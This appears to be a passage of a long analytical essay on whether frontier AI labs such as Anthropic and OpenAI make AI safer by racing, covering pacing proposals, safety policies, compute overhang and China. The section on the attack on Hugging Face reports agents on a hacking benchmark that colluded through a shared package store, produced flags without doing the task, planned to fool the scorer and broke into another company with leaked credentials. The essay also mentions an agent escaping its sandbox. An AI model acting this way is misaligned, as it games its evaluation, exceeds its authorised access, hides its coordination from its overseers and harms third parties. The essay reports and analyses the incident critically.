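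Wiblin asked whether other companies would slow down at all if Anthropic dropped out. Karnofsky replied that AI progress would slow, mainly because fewer people would be working on it. He predicted "a slight slowing down, but not a large" one if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. He would welcome that slowdown in itself but thinks their absence would be bad on balance.

So even Karnofsky believes that abstaining would cause some delay, but he thinks the delay would be worth less than what safety-minded people can achieve inside the companies, which is premise 2. His prediction is an informed guess, and he has an obvious interest in it. It may also be out of date. In July 2025 he could plausibly say that most of the competition didn't want to slow down, but by the end of 2026 Altman was asking for shared limits, and Amodei had published essays in favour of pacing,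 which means slowing gains in capability without stopping development.

### China

China is the most common example of a rival that would carry on regardless. The argument is that if American companies stopped, Chinese companies would build transformative AI instead, and an authoritarian government would control it. Amodei made a version of this argument in September when he warned about leaving AI to authoritarian powers.

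Chinese companies are close enough behind that someone would very likely still build transformative AI if the American labs closed. Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

But the gap also leaves room for restraint. In the race model, a lead lets the front-runner take more care, but it adds no safety if the front-runner never does so. The Chinese progress used to justify racing also depends partly on the race itself, because Chinese labs learn from American results. If the American frontier slowed, the lead might therefore last longer than seven months.

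The argument is weaker still as a defence of any one company. It gives the United States a reason not to abandon the field, but if Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would still be there. A technical gap also doesn't show whether China's government would accept mutual limits. Anyone who claims it never would needs evidence about what that government wants and how well each side could check on the other.

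### A duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, doesn't directly dispute the replaceability argument. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under the screen name So8res (2026), he says he has no confident answer about whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you can build it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that people who choose to take responsibility for building superintelligence also take on "an even greater responsibility" to do everything they can to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to build it.

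This is a good reply because it holds even if we grant the companies nearly everything they ask for. George could accept the job at the weapons laboratory and still have a duty to others to campaign for a treaty that would close the laboratory. If he took the salary and never mentioned the treaty, his claim that he had no choice would start to look like an excuse. The heads of AI companies have far more influence over their circumstances than George had, since governments consult them and their public warnings make news.

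Soares thinks that Anthropic fails this test, partly because its leaders are evasive in public. His example is a television interview in September, in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject. One evasive answer is weak evidence about a company's whole conduct, and Amodei has published a detailed case for slowing the industry down. But the standard seems right, and it applies to every lab that relies on premise 1.

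### What the labs did in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. In August, Axios reported a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In September, after an AI agent escaped from the sealed-off computer environment where OpenAI was training it, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI dates that pause from September 20 to October 1 and says it came "at a real competitive cost".

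Eleven days is about a twentieth of a seven-month lead. The pause therefore shows that a frontier lab can stop briefly, without waiting for its rivals to stop, when something has visibly gone wrong. It is much weaker evidence that a lab would stop for a year because of a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argued that labs must share the same rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind, which suggests that they see the race as a coordination problem. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey the rules, or what would happen to a lab that broke them.

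In the same essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and praise competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. They also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, this means OpenAI would refuse to build an uncontrollable system even if a rival was about to build one, which is close to Solzhenitsyn's maxim. OpenAI therefore could not use premise 1 to excuse building such a system.

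The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text once the first stage of its training is complete. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely options, so lower is better. Researchers often use an equivalent number, the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing them gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki thought shared safety measures were worth that disadvantage.

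Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Kaplan argued that loss leaves out what models learn from reinforcement learning, that labs could game it, and that a cap on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

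Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much that loophole matters. Among downloadable reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capability still rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models (52 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75). If the same holds at the leading labs, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress.

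In the race model, swapping figures like this would be dangerous because teams take less care when they know how close their rivals are. But the model's teams can't make agreements, and real companies need a way to measure capability before they can make an agreement about it. Whether the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is useful depends on whether an agreement follows.

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint pause could look like one. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter labs from cooperating on safety even where the law would allow it, and wants Congress or the regulators to explicitly protect such cooperation. Anthropic asked for official guidance on this in 2024. Pachocki's version of the plan, in which each lab adopts common limits for itself, may carry less legal risk than a joint agreement,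 but a lab could also abandon its limits more easily.

By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published numbers that help a competitor, and neither had accepted a limit. This is weak evidence that the labs can restrain themselves together, but it is enough to make "someone else would build it anyway" a poor reason not to try. OpenAI could name the first limit it would accept and invite Anthropic and Google to match it. If they refused, OpenAI would have better evidence for premise 1 than any lab has now.

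## Whether a careful company at the frontier makes AI safer

Holden Karnofsky's case for working inside AI companies depends on premise 2 of the scaling argument, that a careful company at the frontier makes the outcome safer. Anthropic calls its version of this idea the "race to the top", in which a careful company leads and its rivals adopt safer practices to compete with it. But the company also adds a competitor to the ordinary race, so premise 2 is true only if the company's good influence outweighs the harm from the extra competition.

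### How a careful company could help

*Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic's March 2023 strategy statement, argues that the most serious safety problems may appear only in models close to human ability, so people who want to study those problems need such models. This is plausible for some problems, such as deception, because researchers can learn little about catching deceptive models from one that can't deceive its testers. But researchers don't have to own a model to study it. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. If every frontier lab did this, researchers could study the strongest models without founding another company to build them, although they would depend on the labs for access.

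Safety methods can also spread once a company publishes them. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. A team that included Amodei published it in 2017, before Anthropic existed, and nearly every chatbot developer now uses some version of it. It makes models less likely to help with crimes, but it also made them pleasant enough to sell, and so helped to start the commercial race. Companies will copy a safety method that improves their product whether or not a careful company leads. A harder test of a careful company's influence is whether others copy a method that makes the product slower or more likely to refuse requests.

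Amodei answers that the market rewards good practice through recruits and sometimes through customers and the media, an effect he compares to Adam Smith's invisible hand. His main evidence is that rivals take more interest in a practice after recruits tell them it was the reason they chose Anthropic. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes this tactic but worries that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what attracts talent.

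Customers can also reward less careful companies. In October Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic business but made AI safer. One was to adopt biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that rivals sometimes use this strictness as a selling point against Anthropic.

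Finally, a leading company may be able to influence the law. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, an outsider's reconstruction of the strategy, describes the aim of staying at the frontier as reliably having "a seat at the table". Amodei's nine decisions include Anthropic's part in SB 53, California's AI safety law. But this influence helps the public only if the company asks for good laws. In October, an AI bill drafted by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei's November essay takes the better position that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas.

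Amodei admits that leading the field also accelerates it. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's "top" is far from safe enough.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the good and bad effects combine. Suppose that without the careful company, a rival builds the first transformative AI, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the careful company joins the race, it has a 25% chance of building it first, in which case the risk falls to 10%. Otherwise a rival still builds it first, but in more of a hurry because of the extra competition.

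If the rival's risk rises to 22%, the total risk is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 22% = 19%, so the careful company has made the world slightly safer. If the rival's risk rises to 24%, the total is 20.5%, and the world would have been better off without the company. The break-even point is a rival's risk of about 23.3%.

More generally, let *b* be the risk without the careful company, *p* the chance that it leads, and *c* the risk if it does. The rival's risk can then rise by *p*(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *p*) before the company does more harm than good. With *b* still at 20%, the margin changes a lot with the other two numbers:

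| Chance that the careful company leads | Risk if it leads | How far the rival's risk can rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1 percentage points |
| 25% | 10% | 3.3 percentage points |
| 25% | 16% | 1.3 percentage points |
| 50% | 10% | 10 percentage points |

A company that probably won't lead can therefore make its rivals only slightly hastier before it does more harm than good. But if its example makes them more careful on balance, and their risk falls to 18%, the total risk falls to 16%. The company then does some good even if it never leads, which is why the race to the top matters so much to Anthropic's case.

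The gap between 10% and 20% is also open to dispute. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are hard but solvable with its methods, and that otherwise "things look rather grim for everyone". In the second case, a careful company's AI would be nearly as dangerous as anyone else's, with almost no benefit to offset the extra competition. The example also ignores timing, since a company that speeds up the arrival of transformative AI leaves everyone less time to prepare.

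### Whether rivals copied Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to test their models for severe risks and reduce those risks where necessary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the only three of the sixteen that already had detailed policies. By the time a later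 edition came out, four more companies had made the same promise, and twelve had published policies, including Meta and Microsoft.

This is the best evidence for the race to the top, but the order of events doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the rest. The British government had also asked leading companies to describe such policies before its own AI summit in November 2023. But Anthropic had been lobbying governments for the idea, so it may have influenced rivals partly through governments. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's first two years, it counted the similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a success. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which is otherwise critical, also credits Anthropic with getting both companies to write them.

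It is unclear how much safety the companies copied. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated the labs' voluntary commitments against six requirements of legitimate authority and found that the commitments failed four. They have no democratic mandate, no outside body can punish a breach, the people affected can't contest a lab's decisions, and nothing takes over if a lab's own controls fail. These are one analyst's ratings, and they concern how the labs govern themselves, not how dangerous their models are. Rost also acknowledges that the labs have built more safety infrastructure than any law required.

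Some critics think the copying did harm. They argue that Anthropic offered governments a weak form of self-regulation, which delayed the kind of approval process required for new medicines and aircraft. This is hard to assess because nobody knows whether governments would otherwise have created such a process.

### Whether the policies weakened together

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive said this was partly because the company did not want to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

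That explanation poses a problem for premise 2. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would lead other companies to adopt similar standards, and it gave up the central promise because they hadn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

OpenAI had loosened its own policy earlier, in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to let itself adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The evidence about Google DeepMind is thinner because it is an opinion from its chief executive, not a change of policy. Semafor reports that he, like Amodei, has suggested that no single company can slow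 down without help from regulators.

So at least two of the three companies have made their restraint depend on what their rivals do. If each company may relax when another does, the least careful company can set the standard for all of them. Rost argues more generally that when one lab weakens its standards, others have a commercial reason to follow.

The laws have lasted better than the pledges. GovAI writes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A lab can change its own policy at any time, but not a law. But SB 53 doesn't do what Anthropic's original pledge did. Rost notes that the law requires companies to report incidents but gives nobody the authority to stop a model's release.

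### Whether Anthropic sped up its rivals

Critics on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, have argued that Anthropic's founders acted as "moderate accelerationists". They point first to OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. Four of Anthropic's seven founders also helped write OpenAI's January 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably as developers increase model size, data and computing power. The critics say that publishing such results drew competitors' attention to scaling.

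The critics also dispute that someone else would have done the same work just as soon. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind large language models, but its executives did not make these models a priority until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The critics guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's group removed most of the obstacles.

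The estimate of a few years is only a guess, but the claim that the founders sped up AI is convincing. It isn't direct evidence about Anthropic, because most of the speedup happened before the company existed, and Anthropic had no product on the market when ChatGPT set off the race. The founders' work at OpenAI is more useful as an earlier trial of the same strategy. Amodei's group wanted to get ahead so that it would have time to make the strongest models safe, and it expected OpenAI's leaders to hold those models back, but OpenAI soon began selling access to GPT-3. Amodei and his colleagues gained control over what to release by founding their own company, but they also added a competitor.

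Critics also complain that Anthropic has released more advanced models than it led people to expect. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus in 2024 and later models that it described as advancing the frontier. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, quotes Amodei as saying on an earlier podcast that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models much bigger than other organisations'.

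This change probably did intensify the race, because a company that sells second-best models gives its rivals little reason to speed up. Nobody has a good measure of the effect. OpenAI and Google were already competing with each other, and it is hard to tell which releases they would have delayed if Claude had been weaker.

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied on LessWrong that many of the critics' factual claims are wrong and that the critics undervalue the company's safety research. One of Anthropic's early investors doubted that refusing to invest would have helped, because the founders could have raised the same money elsewhere. Another commenter argued, much as Karnofsky does, that keeping worried people out of AI companies does more harm than the small delay does good. That argument is somewhat persuasive, but it assumes that worried people stay careful after they join,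 and the weakened pledges are a reason to doubt that they do.

It also leaves out what people can achieve by quitting. The writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes a strategy focused on getting labs to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. A suggestive example comes from Anthropic, where Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a public warning and Amodei's first essay in favour of slowing down appeared within days. The timing doesn't prove that the resignation led to the essay, but it is about as strong as much of the evidence for the race to the top.

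### A lead that caution uses up

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic's actions reveal a three-step plan. First, Anthropic races to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. Then it pauses and uses its lead for safety research. Finally, it lets AI improve itself from there and gambles on a "pivotal act", a decisive action that would end the danger from other AI projects. This is CA23's inference, not Anthropic's own account of its strategy.

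CA23 calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants Anthropic six points:

- Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and Anthropic has one of the few fully worked-out plans for it.
- The strategy might be the best one available if there is almost no risk that AI will pursue goals its makers didn't intend.
- People today are not very moral, which may be a reason for Anthropic to gather power.
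- Anthropic's models misbehave less in ordinary ways than OpenAI's do.
- Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.
- Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

In the last two points, the critic concedes a good part of premise 2, and the points carry more weight than they would coming from Amodei. The second is a much smaller concession than it looks, because Anthropic's stated reason for existing is that the risk is serious.

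CA23's first objection is that Anthropic will probably be less than a month ahead when it needs that time for safety work. If so, the 10% in the worked example is too optimistic. A company whose rival is three weeks behind can't do much extra safety work without losing its lead, so its risk would be closer to the rival's.

Anthropic's best example of using its lead well shows the same difficulty. Constantin reports that Anthropic first had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime it gave access to just a few partner organisations, which used the models to strengthen their defences. Only a company at or near the front can give defenders this head start, because if a company in third place holds back a model, attackers can use a better one.

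But Amodei thinks the delay used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* had listed its developer, Zhipu AI, among six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a safety framework. Anthropic's caution gave defenders some months to prepare, but Zhipu was catching up and had not yet joined the race to the top.

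Anthropic's latest, smaller offer is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this plainly inadequate and considers a scenario in which AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. The waits would then add only twelve weeks in total.

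The waiting period could still provide better evidence about the race to the top than most of what Anthropic has done so far. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that when Amodei called for slower progress in September, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all agreed within hours. Trent suspects that the proposal would mainly protect the leading companies from competition. The three gave up nothing by agreeing, whereas a rival that adopted the same 14-day wait would give up some research speed. If that rival kept to the wait while another company was catching up, it would be doing what Anthropic says its example can persuade rivals to do.

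## Whether scaling fast is safer than going slowly

According to premise 3 of the scaling argument, a careful company has to scale fast to stay at the frontier, which requires capital and revenue. Some lab leaders have gone further and claimed that moving fast is itself safer. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, described four futures, in which AGI arrives soon or late and then improves slowly or quickly. Many people at the company thought an early arrival followed by slow improvement would be safest.

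The case for scaling fast draws on spare chips, gradual release, the cost of training, and the help that strong models can give with safety research.

### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is a stock of chips that developers could use to build more capable AI but haven't yet. If a government stopped companies from training larger models while chip factories kept working, the stock would grow during the pause. When the pause ended, a company could immediately train a far larger model, and nobody would have experience with the models in between.

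Suppose that the compute in the largest training run normally quadruples every year, and that a pause covers the next two years:

| Policy | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pause | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Pause in training, but chips pile up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| Pause in training and in buying chips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| No pause, but chips and training only double each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

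If chips pile up during a pause, researchers lose a valuable chance to study models at 4 and 16 before they face one at 64. But the pause doesn't make the model at 64 arrive any earlier than it otherwise would have, and if models become dangerous at 16, the pause still delays the danger by a year.

The jump also disappears if the government limits chips as well as training, or lifts the pause in stages. The overhang is therefore a weak objection to going slowly, though it is a good objection to a badly designed pause.

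The overhang argument also fits poorly with what the companies buy. Anyone who worries about an overhang should want fewer chips, yet Anthropic alone has committed to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure. Many of those chips will serve customers, but a lab can move them to training or research later. Each year of buying strengthens the overhang argument against a future pause, so a company that uses the argument is partly creating the overhang it warns about.

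A small version of the catch-up effect may already be visible. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first stage of training a model, while its other research continued. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, used a forecasting model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. He would rather limit the compute companies may use for AI research.

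### Gradual release

OpenAI also argued in its 2023 essay that releasing increasingly powerful systems gives people and governments time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulations. Developers see how people misuse each system and can fix its flaws while it is still too weak to do much damage. A lab that worked in secret until it had AGI would not get this experience.

This is a reason to take small steps, but not to take them quickly. A lab could release equally small improvements half as often, which would give everyone more time to adapt to each one. Adapting quickly is especially hard for governments. Amodei wrote in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses.

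Competition makes gradual release riskier too. A lab that expects a rival to launch next week has a reason to cut testing short, leaving customers to discover flaws that its testers should have found. The public is also adapting to weaker systems than the labs already have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones.

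### Capital

OpenAI took investors' money in 2019 because it thought it needed billions of dollars. It reasoned that frontier training costs more than donors will give, and that investors want a return, which only products people will pay for can provide. Its account of frontier costs has held up very well.

But it gives a company a reason to scale only if staying at the frontier makes AI safer, which is premise 2. A company that did its safety research on slightly weaker models would need much less money, and Amodei himself says a careful company keeps some influence even when it is behind the frontier.

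Raising the money also makes it harder to slow down later. Anthropic has $70 billion in commitments due within twelve months. At its second-quarter 2026 rate, it would bring in about $46 billion in revenue over the same period. The share sale can cover the difference for now, but in the long run Anthropic needs fast-growing sales to pay bills this large, and it gets those sales by building better models.

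The race between labs also raises the cost of staying at the frontier. If all the labs slowed down together, each could keep its place while spending less. Amodei (2026) accepts the main part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

### AI-assisted safety

The labs hope that strong models will do much of the work of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. If that works, a lab with such a model could solve in months problems that would take people alone years.

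Amodei expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. This is most plausible for work that a computer can check automatically, such as coding and mathematics, where reinforcement learning has already improved models a lot.

Much of alignment research is harder to check. It requires finding failures that nobody has learned to measure and deciding which research is worth doing. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

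The same models also help labs make AI more capable, and progress there is often easy to measure, since a lab can check whether a program runs faster or a model gets more answers right. AI may therefore speed up capability research more than safety research. To avoid this, a lab would have to hold back its capability research once its models were good enough to help with safety. AI-assisted safety is therefore an argument for scaling to that point and then slowing down.

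Lifland doubts that even this would be enough. He doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping.

### How Amodei came to favour slowing down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei still thinks the idea "made little sense back then", because researchers could not have used the time well. He argues that the models of 2023 could not carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models, he writes, are an "almost endless gold mine" for alignment research.

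This is a decent argument about alignment research, but governments need time too. Amodei complained in his June essay that government action on AI was at least a year behind the technology, and slower AI development in 2023 would have narrowed that gap. His answer was that lawmakers could not yet see what form the risks would take and might have written useless rules. That is a good reason not to have written detailed rules in 2023, but lawmakers could still have started building an agency to write them later.

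In the June essay, Amodei asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and for government power to block unsafe ones, much as aviation regulators can block unsafe aircraft. He added that more aggressive measures might become necessary, perhaps soon. On September 12, he called for companies to improve AI capabilities more slowly.

Amodei's two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July.

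### The attack on Hugging Face

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On July 8 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found that they shared a store of software packages and turned it into a message board. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

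Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. They wrongly expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they set out to fool it. Hundreds of agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

To learn how the scorer worked, the agents looked for records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next afternoon an agent ran its own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90 percent of the 533 then active on the board. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

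OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The three investigators spent six days at the company and had often unreliable AI agents do much of their reading, so the smaller details may be wrong.

The incident exposed a serious flaw while the damage was small, and someone who favours speed could say this is how gradual progress is meant to work. But OpenAI was not releasing anything, and it learned of the flaw only after the agents had harmed another company. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a guess, but he also points out that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

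In *「超知能」近づく？*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026), both critics of AI hype, argue that this year's hacking incidents were security failures and that talk of "runaway models" shifts the blame from companies to their products. They are right that OpenAI is responsible, since it gave the agents impossible tasks and a shared store. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Whichever view is right, a company that fails to notice its own agents attacking someone has a reason to slow down.

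### How fast AI is improving

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tracks progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, or growing eightfold each year. The November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

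METR also studied how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, who summarises the study, reports that METR attributed most of the speedup to AI and found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster.

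METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot with a similar result. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either an older or a newer Claude model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

Progress looks slower on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For the same models at an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed and 41 times as long as Google's showed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

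These results are a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do whole jobs by itself, but they don't refute METR's study of Anthropic. That study estimated how fast capabilities were improving overall, which already reflects the parts of research that AI does badly. Even at the bottom of METR's range, safety researchers have less time per step than they had a year ago.

### What the pacing essays ask for

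Amodei's September essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic has committed to do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

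Companies going slowly would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. Amodei thinks that spending "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Part 2, published on November 30, turns the proposal into an outline for American law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities. Amodei also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, because he thinks it would be dangerous for AI to build its own successors without human involvement. A company would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic's own trial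 version of this wait lasts 14 days.

Lifland likes the waiting period but finds it much too short. Using a forecasting model, he estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day version throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. Unless they are far too low, the waiting period would provide only a fraction of the year or two that Amodei hopes for, and the power to block unsafe models would have to provide most of the rest.

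A year or two is also longer than the lead of about seven months that American labs have had over Chinese ones. Amodei would protect that lead with chip export controls, which might extend it. Unless they do, the slowdown he described as valuable in September depends on his third step, an agreement with China. Lifland criticises him for writing little about that step in November. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate.

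### Who still defends full speed

Accelerationists oppose slowing AI down. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) claims that any slowing will lead to preventable deaths. But accelerationists mostly think that the benefits are enormous and the dangers exaggerated, which is a claim about premise 5. They offer little support for the idea that speed makes a dangerous technology safer.

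The heads of the leading labs no longer publicly defend building AI at full speed, but they don't want to stop either. OpenAI has paused some of its work and proposed shared limits on capability, but insists it must keep building smarter AI. Amodei still rejects a pause, and the first reason he gives is that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Lifland partly agrees with that reason. If talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing. On this view, a careful company should go no faster than its rivals force it to, and should also try to get them to slow down.

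## What mission drift is and how to test for it

Premise 4 of the scaling argument is that the means break no promise and wrong no one in a way that the end cannot excuse. The founding missions are the obvious promises to examine first, since OpenAI and Anthropic both raised money and hired people by announcing what they were for. A critic who accuses either company of mission drift has to show that its actual aims have moved away from its founding purpose. Showing that its conduct changed isn't enough, because any organisation that lasts a decade will do things its founders didn't plan.

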